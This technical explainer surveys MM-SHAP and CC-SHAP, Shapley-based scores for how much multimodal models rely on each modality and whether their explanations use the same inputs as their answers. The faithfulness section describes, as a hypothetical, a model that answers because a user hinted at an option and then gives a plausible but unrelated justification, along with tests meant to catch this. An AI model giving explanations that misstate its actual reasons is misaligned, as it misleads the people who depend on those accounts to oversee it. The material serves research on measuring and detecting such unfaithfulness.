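In 2021 two studies of this kind reached opposite conclusions. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing swapped in random images or captions and found that text mattered more in every model they tested. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott deleted parts of the input and found that their models needed the image to predict hidden words but didn't need the text to predict hidden parts of the image. LXMERT was the only model that both studies tested.

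Parcalabescu and Frank blame part of this disagreement on the use of accuracy. If a model gives a wrong answer both with and without the image, $V$ is zero, even if the model relied on the image and misread it. Accuracy also fails for models that judge whether a caption matches an image. Given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model reports a mismatch. It also reports a mismatch when the image is missing, so $V$ is zero even if the model carefully compared the picture with the caption.

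Some researchers keep accuracy but use it as the value function of a game whose players are whole modalities. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) does this for vision, audio and text in ten models, corrupting the absent modalities instead of removing them. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) studies misinformation detectors with two players, image and text. It values a coalition at the number of modalities in it if the model's prediction is correct, and at zero otherwise. If the model is right whenever it has the image and wrong when it has only the text, the image gets 1.5 and the text gets 0.5, even though adding the text never changes whether the prediction is correct.

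Measures like these show how much each modality helps a model give correct outputs, whereas MM-SHAP measures how much each modality affects the output, correct or not. The two kinds of measure can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

Attention weights don't depend on accuracy, but Parcalabescu and Frank reject them too, partly for the reasons given in the first section. The weights are even harder to combine into one score with two modalities, because the model has attention within the text, within the image, and between them in both directions. And a token with a low attention weight can still have a large effect on the output.

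### How the score works

MM-SHAP treats every word token and every image patch as a player and the model's output, such as the probability that caption and image match, as the value. Coalitions mix words and patches freely. Only after estimating the Shapley values does the method group them by modality:

$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j}|\phi_j|},\qquad \text{V-SHAP}=1-\text{T-SHAP}.$$

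T-SHAP is the textual share and V-SHAP is the visual share. Parcalabescu and Frank ignore the signs of the Shapley values because they want to know whether a token is active, regardless of whether it raises or lowers the prediction. They argue that the Shapley axioms let them add up token values within a modality, and that additivity lets them average the scores over a dataset.

MM-SHAP masks parts of an image by blacking out patches in the image itself, because features that a network has already computed for one region may contain information about its neighbours. Special tokens that gather information from the whole input always get a value of zero, since they belong to neither modality. Most images in the study had 16 patches.

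### Results for six models

Parcalabescu and Frank first applied the score to CLIP, LXMERT and four versions of ALBEF, each fine-tuned for a different purpose. The four tasks were question answering on VQA, question answering on GQA, matching images with captions, and VALSE, a benchmark in which a small change to a caption makes it wrong. The matching task included 1,500 samples from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For an input with $p$ parts, they sampled $2p+1$ coalitions, or about 81 for a typical MSCOCO caption and its image. The table gives average T-SHAP in per cent.

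| Model | MSCOCO, correct caption | MSCOCO, random caption | VALSE, correct caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3 | 52.9 | 50.7 |
| LXMERT | 35.5 | 62.8 | 41.9 |
| ALBEF, tuned for retrieval on MSCOCO | 63.4 | 54.3 | 60.9 |
| ALBEF, tuned for retrieval on Flickr30k | 61.1 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| ALBEF, tuned to locate objects | 56.6 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| ALBEF, tuned for question answering | 64.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |

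They concluded that, on average, LXMERT leans towards images, ALBEF towards text, and CLIP towards neither. Scores for single inputs had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

For LXMERT, the MM-SHAP paper sides with Frank and colleagues against Gat and colleagues. But the 41.9% it cites comes from VALSE, while Gat's score comes from visual question answering (VQA). On VQA, Gat's method gives LXMERT 41.6 for text and 32.5 for images, a text share of 56%, and T-SHAP is 51.5%. Much of the apparent conflict over LXMERT therefore comes from comparing different tasks.

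Accuracy and T-SHAP were almost unrelated across VALSE samples, with correlations around 0.02 and rarely as high as 0.12. When LXMERT had to count objects in a test designed to counter a preference for small numbers, its accuracy at ranking the correct caption above the false one fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, while T-SHAP moved only from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank take this stability as a sign that the score measures how much a model uses text or images, not how well it performs. T-SHAP does respond to some changes in the input, since LXMERT's score jumped from 35.5% to 62.8% on random captions, so the stability is not explained by a score that hardly responds to anything.

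Like any percentage, T-SHAP leaves out the size of the total, so it can't distinguish a model whose output depends heavily on its input from one whose output barely changes. The version of ALBEF tuned for question answering put every VALSE pair into the same class, whatever the caption, and still received a T-SHAP of 62.4%.

### Results for decoders

The models in the first study were encoders, which return a single score or choose from a list of answers. Most current models are decoders, which write their answers one token at a time. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended MM-SHAP to four decoders, each with 7 billion parameters.

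A decoder's answer may have several tokens, and each input part then has a separate Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ for every output token $t$. The method first converts these values into ratios and then averages them over the $T$ output tokens:

$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|},\qquad \bar r_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t.$$

T-SHAP then uses the magnitudes $|\bar r_j|$ in place of $|\phi_j|$. The table gives the results in per cent for 100 VQA samples. The models explained each answer either after giving it or by reasoning step by step beforehand.

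| Model | Answer | Explanation afterwards | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 |

The answers relied heavily on text, and the explanations relied more on the image than the answers did. A later section covers whether an answer and its explanation rely on the same inputs.

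These percentages are easy to misread because the text includes the prompt. One of the multiple-choice prompts contains an instruction to choose between (A) and (B), and ends with an open bracket. If those words are hidden, the model is unlikely to produce a letter, whatever the image shows. Instructions about the format can therefore receive a large share of the credit for "text" even when the model uses the image. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025), which adapted MM-SHAP to models that answer questions about recordings, hid only words of the question and left the system instructions in place.

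When an answer has more than one token, the order of averaging and taking magnitudes can also affect the score. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and a word has a ratio of 0.5 for both, while a patch has 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The patch's average is zero, so T-SHAP is 100%. Taking magnitudes before averaging would give 50%. Parcalabescu and Frank defend averaging by arguing that all output tokens should count equally, but they acknowledge that they can't show it to be better than the alternatives.

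*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method and finds a much more even split between text and image than MM-SHAP does. It estimates how much information about the output appears only in a model's internal representation of the text, and how much appears only in its representation of the image. The text's share of this unique information was 59% for LLaVA-1.5 on VQA. For comparison, T-SHAP on VQA was 87% for BakLLaVA, which combines the same architecture with another language model.

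The two numbers measure different things, since Amit and colleagues leave out information that the modalities share or that arises only from combining them. Their score may also be biased towards 50%. When they replaced the text with meaningless filler, the text's share fell only from 57.4% to 52.3%. Their result is therefore weak evidence that T-SHAP exaggerates the role of text.

### Three text shares for one caption

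The three-player caption example has Shapley values of 8/30 for T1, −1/30 for T2 and 11/30 for the image. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate the text's share from these values or from the underlying game.

| Method | Text | Image | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add magnitudes (T-SHAP) | 9/30 | 11/30 | 45.0% |
| Add signed values | 7/30 | 11/30 | 38.9% |
| Make the whole text one player | 1/4 | 7/20 | 41.7% |

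The signed values and the one-player values both add up to 0.6, the amount by which the output rose. The magnitudes add up to 20/30, or 0.667. T2 lowered the output by 1/30, but T-SHAP counts this as a positive contribution, which raises the total by 2/30. The magnitudes therefore don't satisfy efficiency. T-SHAP is a share of the total magnitude, so 45% doesn't mean the text supplied 45% of the rise in the output.

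Additivity fails as well. The caption game is a sum of three simpler games, in which T1's Shapley values are 0.3, −1/30 and 0. These add up to 8/30, T1's value in the caption game, but their magnitudes add up to 10/30.

Shapley values are consistent, but their magnitudes need not be, as a small change to the model shows. Suppose T2 becomes harmless, so that the model returns 0.9 for the full input instead of 0.8. No part's marginal contributions fall, and each part now contributes more to one coalition. The Shapley values become 0.3, 0 and 0.4. T2's value has risen from −1/30 to 0, as consistency requires, but its magnitude has fallen. T-SHAP therefore drops from 45% to 42.9%, while the signed text share rises from 38.9% to 42.9%. Treating the text as one player now also gives 42.9%, so all the disagreement in the table came from one mildly harmful word.

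The null player property still holds. If no word or group of words ever changes the output, every word's Shapley value is zero, and so is T-SHAP. Symmetry holds for individual words and patches, because equal values have equal magnitudes, but it doesn't extend to whole modalities. If a model's output rises only when all 20 words and all 10 patches are present, text and image are equally indispensable, yet each word or patch gets 1/30 of the rise, so the text gets two thirds. Treating each modality as one player would give each 50%.

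Parcalabescu and Frank match the number of patches to the number of words, which also gives 50% here. The meaning of the score depends on this adjustment, because the axioms contain no rule about how finely to cut an image.

Their printed formula for the Shapley value has an error, but it doesn't affect the score. It divides each marginal contribution by

$$\gamma=\frac{(n-1)!}{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!},$$

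whereas the correct divisor has $n!$ on top. Every value is therefore $n$ times too large. In the caption example the formula gives 0.8, −0.1 and 1.1, which add up to 1.8 instead of 0.6. The factor of 3 cancels in the ratio, and T-SHAP is still 45%. The decoder paper repeats the formula, and the factor cancels there too.

Morais and Fuentes print yet another divisor, $n!/(|S|!\,(n-|S|)!)$. Its error depends on the size of the coalition, so it doesn't cancel. Using the divisor as printed would give a T-SHAP of 41.4% in the example. They computed their values with the standard SHAP software, so the misprint shouldn't have affected their results.

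### Why use magnitudes at all?

Signed sums also have a serious fault, because positive and negative contributions cancel. If one word raises the output by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the signed total for the text is zero even though the model is using the text. This can realistically happen in caption matching, where a wrong word should lower the score that the correct words have raised.

A signed share can also be meaningless. For Gemini 2.0, *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* reports values of 0.07 for vision, −0.24 for audio and 0.25 for text on synthetic data. These add up to 0.08, so the share would be over 300% for text and −300% for audio. The benchmark omits percentages whenever a value is negative. Using magnitudes would give shares of 12%, 43% and 45%, but a reader could easily take the 43% to mean that the audio was useful, when clean audio made the model less accurate.

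Mismatched captions cause the same problem for signed shares. A model may return a low score both for a mismatched pair and for an input with everything hidden, leaving almost no difference between the two scores to divide into shares. Parcalabescu and Frank criticised accuracy for failing on such pairs, so they had good reason not to adopt a signed share.

Taking magnitudes only partly prevents cancellation, though, because a single part's positive and negative effects can cancel within its own Shapley value before the magnitude is taken.

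The loss of direction matters most when a study judges whether a model uses a modality well. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, applied the same kind of ratio to six speech recognition systems that combine sound with video of the speaker's lips, and concluded that the systems have a persistent bias towards audio. In clean conditions, the audio share was 63% to 73% for most of the systems. Under severe noise, it was still 38% to 46%.

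The drop in the audio share shows that most of the systems adapted to the noise. One system, Auto-AVSR, stayed near 57% throughout, which fits its design, since it merges sound and video with fixed weights. The magnitudes don't show how the systems used the noisy sound, because audio that supported the words in the transcript would count the same as audio that worked against them.

A simple remedy is to report the positive and negative totals separately. In the caption example, the totals would be 8/30 and −1/30 for the text, and 11/30 and 0 for the image. Readers could compute either T-SHAP or the signed share from these four numbers.

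### Averages over inputs

Parcalabescu and Frank compare models by averaging T-SHAP over a dataset, and they justify this by citing additivity. But additivity applies only to games with the same players, and different captions have different words. Even if the players matched, additivity wouldn't justify the averaging, because T-SHAP is a ratio of magnitudes and the average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

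Suppose one input has text and image magnitudes of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.01 and 0.09. Their T-SHAP scores are 90% and 10%, which average to 50%. Adding the magnitudes across inputs first gives 0.91 for text out of a total of 1.10, or 83%. The average suggests a balanced model, while the pooled figure suggests one that depends mostly on text.

Both figures are valid. The average gives every input the same weight, so it suits measuring how a typical prediction divides between text and image. Pooling gives more weight to inputs that move the output a lot, so a few of them can dominate. Additivity gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and researchers should state which they used.

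Unlike the decoder study, Cappellazzo and colleagues add up the magnitudes over all the output tokens of a transcript before taking the ratio. A word that the system could guess from the earlier words, with little help from sound or video, therefore has little influence on the score.

Additivity justifies averaging Shapley values across inputs when the players are whole modalities and the signs are kept, because every input then has the same players. *Lluna* (2026) reports such averages, based on exact Shapley values, for models with several modalities. On one task, the subtitles had an average value of −0.007 nats (a unit of log probability), which is close to zero. But the subtitles also worked well in combination with sound and vision, and a single value per modality can't show this.

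### When sampling error looks like balance

Estimated Shapley values contain errors, which averaging can cancel in signed values but not in magnitudes. If a token's true value is zero, its estimates will fall on both sides of zero, and their average over many runs will be close to zero. But their magnitudes are all positive. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average magnitude is about $0.8\sigma$, and adding more inputs won't reduce it.

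Consider an input with ten words and ten patches. One word has a Shapley value of 0.5, and each other part has effects that cancel out, giving it a value of zero. The true T-SHAP is 100%. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the nine other words add about 0.36 to the text's total and the patches add about 0.40 to the image's, so the estimated score is around 68%. As the errors grow, the score moves towards the text's share of the parts, which is 50% here.

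Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that about 81 coalitions give only approximate scores for one input, and they used ten times as many for their worked examples. They consider the smaller number sufficient for whole datasets because fluctuations average out. Errors in either direction do average out, but errors also push every magnitude upward, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. The errors may also be large. With the method of sampling orders described in the previous section, $2p+1$ runs of the model are enough for about two orders. In the caption example, where T1's value is 0.267, two independent orders would give a typical error of 0.19.

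Since the study uses similar numbers of words and patches, a score near 50% could mean that CLIP relies equally on both modalities or that the estimates are too noisy to show which one it prefers. Computing the scores again with many more coalitions would help to tell these apart, because a real balance would stay at 50%. Noise would pull the scores for LXMERT and ALBEF towards 50%, so their true preferences are probably stronger than reported. The same applies to the decoders, whose text shares of 85% and above can't come from noise if the numbers of words and patches are similar.

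One result for music may be an example of the problem. Morais and Fuentes cut each recording into as many segments as the question had tokens and averaged over ten random orders. Qwen-Audio answered 44% of the questions correctly, with an audio share of 23%. MU-LLaMA answered 30% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, with an audio share of 50%. Morais and Fuentes describe MU-LLaMA as balanced and infer that accuracy and the use of audio are unrelated.

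But they also found that MU-LLaMA's negative values were as strong as its positive ones and that its large values were spread throughout the recordings. Noisy estimates would look much the same. Qwen-Audio's values, by contrast, were often positive when the relevant sound occurred, even though its audio share was low. Its average audio share rose to 73% when they asked it to describe the recordings instead of answering multiple-choice questions, so this model's score clearly depends on the task.

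### Total and per-part contributions in video

With video, the modalities can differ greatly in their number of parts, because one video can supply hundreds of frames and a question may have ten words. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video is not Worth a Thousand Words*, computed two scores from the same Shapley values. They treated multiple-choice questions about videos as having three modalities (the video, the question and the answer options), and used whole frames and whole words as players. They used the model's logit for the correct answer as the value.

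*Modality Contribution* is the MM-SHAP ratio extended to three groups. *Per-Feature Contribution* uses the average magnitude in each group instead of the total. If group $m$ has $n_m$ parts, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{MC}_m=\frac{\sum_{i\in m}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|},\qquad \mathrm{PFC}_m=\frac{M_m}{\sum_k M_k},\qquad M_m=\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i\in m}|\phi_i|.$$

Pollard and Wray also divide all the values for a question by the largest magnitude, but this cancels in both ratios.

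They tested six models on four datasets, with 50 or 60 questions from each. The tests took about 7,200 GPU hours. The table shows four of the models on EgoSchema, which has questions about three-minute first-person videos. All scores are percentages, and the contributions are listed in the order video, question, answers.

| Model | Frames | Modality Contribution | Per-Feature Contribution | Accuracy | Accuracy without video | Accuracy without question |
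|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 10 | 20 / 36 / 44 | 51 / 36 / 13 | 36 | 22 | 42 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15 / 15 / 70 | 16 / 36 / 48 | 72 | 46 | 76 |
| LongVA | 128 | 12 / 13 / 75 | 7 / 36 / 57 | 48 | 38 | 42 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30 / 14 / 56 | 14 / 40 / 46 | 70 | 44 | 64 |

VideoLLaMA3 relies on video more than InternVideo does when measured by total contribution (30% against 20%), but far less when measured by contribution per part (14% against 51%). The main reason is that VideoLLaMA3's total is spread over 180 frames, while InternVideo's is spread over only 10.

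Dividing by the number of parts corrects for one arbitrary choice but makes the score depend strongly on another, the unit that counts as a part. If someone combined VideoLLaMA3's 180 frames into 10 clips and the total magnitude stayed the same, its Per-Feature Contribution from video would rise from 14% to over 70%. The total might change, though, because values with opposite signs can cancel when frames are combined.

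The accuracies suggest that Modality Contribution is the better guide to a modality's overall importance. Removing the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 26 percentage points, while removing the question lowered it by 6. Modality Contribution also ranks the video above the question, but Per-Feature Contribution ranks it well below. For LLaVA-Video, removing the question slightly improved accuracy, yet the question's Per-Feature Contribution was more than twice the video's. With 50 questions, each answer changes accuracy by 2 points, so only the large differences mean much. Per-Feature Contribution is better read as a comparison between an average frame and an average word.

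Pollard and Wray conclude that the models under-use video. Both scores support this for most of the models, but the evidence is less clear for VideoLLaMA3. For that model, video had the largest total contribution on LVBench, where the videos last about an hour and the questions and answers together average only 39 words. With 180 frames, estimates of pure noise would give video a Modality Contribution of about 82%. They would also give each modality a third of the Per-Feature Contribution, so noise can't explain the low scores per frame.

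Sampling error might also explain some of their observations about single frames. Nearly identical frames sometimes received very different values, and the models' most influential frames had almost no correlation with a ranking they asked Gemini to produce. They infer that the models often focus on irrelevant frames. But VideoLLaMA3's inputs on EgoSchema had over 300 parts, so the 5,000 coalitions they sampled would cover only about 16 orders. They chose 5,000 by testing FrozenBiLM, which uses 10 frames.

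The values contain some information about the frames. When Pollard and Wray hid every frame with a negative value, VideoLLaMA3's accuracy rose by 7 to 15 points on the four datasets. Hiding the frames with positive values lowered it by 2 to 12 points. The values measure support for the correct answer, so choosing frames by sign uses knowledge of that answer. Some improvement was therefore to be expected, but values that were only noise would not have produced that improvement.

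They also added up to 20 wrong options to each question and found that this raised the Per-Feature Contribution of the video and the question and lowered that of the answers. They recommend extra options as an easy way to make models depend more on the video. Some of this change could come from how the score is calculated, because extra options add words, and if most of those words have little effect, they lower the average for the answers.

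The drop in accuracy when the video is hidden gives a partial check. With ten extra answer options, LLaVA-Video's drop grew from 26 to 48 points on EgoSchema and from 7 to 17 points on LVBench. VideoLLaMA3's drop grew from 26 to 40 points on EgoSchema but shrank from 20 to 15 on LVBench. Extra options also make guessing less successful, so accuracy has further to fall when the video is missing. The recommendation may be sound, but the rise in Per-Feature Contribution isn't enough to establish it.

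## CC-SHAP, a score for whether an explanation uses the same inputs as the answer

The vision-language decoders in the previous section relied more on the image when explaining an answer than when giving it. A language model generates an explanation one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing forces the explanation to depend on the same parts of the input as the answer. For example, a model might choose option A because the user suggested it, then justify A with a plausible argument about the question.

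Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the reasoning that led to the answer. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) proposed CC-SHAP, a score that compares the inputs that influenced the answer with the inputs that influenced the explanation. They call what it measures self-consistency, and they argue that earlier tests of faithfulness also measured only self-consistency.

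### From Shapley values to a single number

The players are the input tokens. As in MM-SHAP for decoders, CC-SHAP computes a set of Shapley values for each of the $T$ tokens the model generates, converts each set into signed ratios, and averages the ratios over the $T$ tokens. An explanation of 50 tokens therefore needs 50 sets of Shapley values.

CC-SHAP does this separately for the answer, giving a profile $a$, and for the explanation, giving a profile $e$. Each profile has one number per input token. Neither profile includes words that only ask for the explanation, such as "Why?"

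The score is 1 minus the cosine distance between the two profiles. Cosine distance is itself 1 minus the cosine similarity, so the score is simply the cosine similarity:

$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the profiles are proportional and −1 if they are exact opposites. The same calculation works for an explanation given after the answer and for chain-of-thought reasoning, which the model writes before answering.

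Suppose three input tokens have ratios of (0.5, −0.1, 0.4) for the answer and (0.4, 0.4, −0.2) for the explanation. The products of each token's two ratios add up to 0.20 − 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.08. The lengths of the profiles are √0.42 ≈ 0.648 and √0.36 = 0.6, so the score is 0.08/(0.648 × 0.6), or about 0.21. The profiles have the same sign only for the first token.

The published Shapley formula has the same misprint as the one in the MM-SHAP paper, and the published average sums $T+1$ terms but divides by $T$. Each error multiplies every value in a profile by the same constant, which cancels in the cosine.

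### What each step keeps

Exact Shapley values have all the usual properties for each generated token. The null player property and symmetry still hold after the conversion to profiles, so an input token that never affects the output gets zero in both profiles, and two input tokens with identical effects get equal numbers.

Converting the Shapley values to ratios loses the efficiency property. The Shapley values for a generated token add up to the change in its probability, but the magnitudes of the ratios add up to 1 whether that change was 0.8 or 0.001. This doesn't affect the score for a one-token answer, because the cosine ignores scale. It does affect the score for explanations, because it gives every generated token equal weight.

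CC-SHAP turns each explanation token's Shapley values into ratios before averaging them, so a token that barely depends on the input counts as much as any other. In an invented two-token explanation, three input tokens have Shapley values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 for the first token, and 0, 0 and 0.01 for the second, which the model could almost have guessed from grammar alone. The ratios are (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their average is (0.375, 0.125, 0.5). If the answer's ratios are (0.75, 0.25, 0), CC-SHAP is 0.62. Adding the Shapley values before taking ratios would give almost exactly 1. Parcalabescu and Frank noticed this problem and added a check for explanation tokens that barely depend on the input, which they describe as very rare.

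The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so by additivity the Shapley values for the whole text are the sums of those for each token. CC-SHAP divides the values for each output token by a different total before averaging them, so additivity no longer applies. This division also breaks consistency, since an input token's ratio can fall while its Shapley value rises. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the log probability of the whole text, although it uses methods that need less computation than Shapley values.

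CC-SHAP keeps the signs of the contributions, which T-SHAP discards. If it used only magnitudes, the example that scored 0.21 would score 0.82, because a token that supported the answer but worked against the explanation would count as agreement. But signed ratios can still cancel when averaged, as they can in MM-SHAP for decoders.

The axioms govern how one game's payout is divided among its players, so they don't cover the final step, where the cosine compares the attributions from two games. The cosine also treats every token as unrelated to every other. If a question mentions lobsters twice, and the answer depends on one mention while the explanation depends on the other, their shared reliance on lobsters adds nothing to the score.

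Sampling error tends to push the score towards zero. If independent errors contribute as much to the squared length of each estimated profile as the true values do, two profiles with identical true values will score about 0.5 instead of 1. Parcalabescu and Frank sampled as few coalitions as they did for MM-SHAP, so a low score could arise because the answer and explanation use the inputs differently or because the estimates are poor.

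### The original experiments

The 2023 study covered 11 open models: GPT-2, plus the base and chat versions of two Llama 2 models, one Mistral model and two Falcon models. It used five tasks with 100 samples each. In e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in ComVE it picks the statement that defies common sense. The other three tasks tested causal judgement, ambiguous pronouns and logical deduction.

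Average scores were close to zero, ranging from −0.37 to 0.35. The table gives the averages on e-SNLI for explanations written after the answer.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that chat models are more self-consistent than base models, with Falcon as an exception. The highest average CC-SHAP score in the study, 0.35, was GPT-2's when it reasoned before answering on ComVE. Its accuracy there was 49%, and guessing would give 50%, so a high score doesn't require good reasoning.

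The study also ran seven existing tests on the same samples. Counterfactual Edits inserts words into the input. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the new words, the explanation fails. Biasing Features adds a hint, such as a suggested answer, and applies a similar rule. Four tests check whether the answer changes when the chain of thought is cut short, given an added mistake, paraphrased or replaced with filler. The seventh test builds a new input from the explanation and checks whether the model still gives the same answer.

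These tests gave very different results. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. The edits mostly didn't affect GPT-2's output, so it scored close to 0% or 100% on many of the tests.

CC-SHAP agreed most often with Counterfactual Edits, but the agreement was weak. Across the 55 combinations of model and task, their correlation was at least 0.1 in 23 and −0.1 or lower in five. It reached 0.2, roughly the threshold for statistical significance with 100 samples, in only nine. Chance would produce fewer than nine, but the correlations are too weak for either measure to substitute for the other.

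Strong agreement with the other tests would not have validated CC-SHAP either, because those tests are themselves unproven. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares several of them with labels that mark individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. On one set of logic questions, the test that adds mistakes agreed with the labels at a kappa of 0.06 to 0.30 across four models, where 0 is chance agreement. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to do better on one corruption test and then checked their scores on the others. Scores on another test improved in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another, so the tests overlap only partly.

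CC-SHAP varied little when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the ComVE experiment three times with seven models. They attribute this to input contributions staying almost the same when the wording of the explanation changes. But they compared averages over 100 samples, which can be stable even if individual scores are noisy. Stable averages also don't rule out the pull towards zero, because it affects every run.

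They found no clear relation between self-consistency and model size, but did not rule one out. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2025) used tests based on edits and reports that, across 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, all of its measures improved with size within each model family. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the later study had far more models and measured something else.

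### Explanations of pictures

Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to vision-language decoders, whose inputs mix words and image patches. The table shows average scores on VQA, where the model answers in its own words, and on VALSE, where it chooses between a correct and an incorrect caption.

| Model | VQA, explanation afterwards | VQA, reasoning first | VALSE, explanation afterwards | VALSE, reasoning first |
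|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.22 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

They concluded that most of these models are less self-consistent than text-only models, partly because the image matters more for explanations than for answers. That difference can't fully explain the scores. On VQA, BakLLaVA's text share fell by 24 percentage points between the answer and the explanation, while LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna's fell by only 5, yet BakLLaVA had the higher CC-SHAP score.

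The form of the answer may also affect the score. On VALSE the answer is a letter, and the inputs that make the letter A likely, such as the option labels, may contribute little to an explanation about a man on a horse. On VQA the explanation can repeat the words of the answer. Three of the four models scored clearly higher on VQA, which is consistent with this effect, although the tasks differ in other ways too. If the effect is real, low scores on multiple-choice tasks partly reflect the format, and comparisons between models tested on different tasks are unreliable.

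### Models edited to have known reasons

It is normally impossible to tell which of two explanations is faithful, because the model's reasons are unknown. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoided this problem by making two versions of a model that give the same answer for different, known reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both versions answer no, one because it has been told that she is a researcher and the other because it has been told that she is a lawyer. The explanation "She is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

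A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava report how often this happens, and random guessing would succeed half the time. In the main experiment, they planted each fact by stating it in the prompt. They wrote the explanations themselves or generated them separately instead of using the model's own. The table gives CC-SHAP's success rate in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

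| Task | Qwen, explanation afterwards | Qwen, reasoning first | Gemma, explanation afterwards | Gemma, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 55.4 | 55.9 | 54.0 | 59.8 |
| Counting objects | 55.1 | 53.9 | 46.6 | 50.6 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 47.5 | 49.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Analogies | 34.5 | 31.8 | 89.8 | 93.9 |

Without the analogies, the average is 53%. The editing worked worst on the analogies, where the results look dramatic. Zaman and Srivastava checked the editing by measuring which explanation was more predictable to each edited model, and for analogies it was the supposedly faithful one less than half the time. The two explanations in each analogy pair also follow fixed templates, one about capitals and one about cities. For the version of the model in which the researchers altered the capitals, the explanation about cities is always the faithful one. A model whose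 scores happened to favour one template would therefore get nearly every pair right or nearly every pair wrong.

CC-SHAP didn't do much better when the researchers edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt. Its success rates ranged from 13% to 58%, or from 23% to 58% with explanations that the edited models wrote themselves. In both cases, the lowest rate was again for analogies.

Among the measures for explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP did better than Counterfactual Edits and simulatability, which tests whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer. But the comparison is unfair to those two because Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. Both measures usually give the same result for the two explanations being compared, so they scored close to zero. Counting a tie as half a success would put them near 50%, about level with CC-SHAP. Among the measures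 for chains of thought, paraphrasing was the most reliable and did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons.

The experiment is also a harsh test of CC-SHAP in particular. The planted fact decides the answer, but it has no Shapley value because it is either in the weights or in a fixed part of the prompt that the researchers never mask. CC-SHAP compares only how the two explanations depend on the words of the question, and "Is Rihanna a singer?" is the same question in both cases. The results are good evidence that CC-SHAP can't detect whether an explanation states the right fact. They are much weaker evidence about whether it can detect an explanation that ignores a decisive word in the input, which is closer to its purpose. A fairer experiment would plant the fact in a part of the input that the method can mask.

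CC-SHAP's long running time has limited further testing. It took about four minutes per example in the original study and about 25 for the LLaVA-NeXT models. Zaman and Srivastava left it out when they extended their experiments to models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. CC-SHAP also requires token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their closed models.

### Different attributions, different scores

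Admoni and colleagues also compared profiles, but replaced Shapley values with LIME and a form of Integrated Gradients, attribution methods that need less computation. This let them analyse over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. Their scores were almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct, which is consistent with GPT-2's high score in the original study.

Admoni and colleagues also compared cosine similarity with Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranking of the input tokens. They sampled five explanations for each answer. On one dataset, with LIME and the larger model, the average cosine similarity was 0.077 for the worst explanation and 0.087 for the best, while the average Spearman correlation was 0.05 for the worst and 0.32 for the best. They conclude that Spearman correlation is the more reliable signal. It does separate the explanations more,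 but noise would also spread the scores out, and without explanations known to be faithful, we can't tell whether the separation is correct.

The two attribution methods ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings of the five explanations would give the same figures on average, although Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate.

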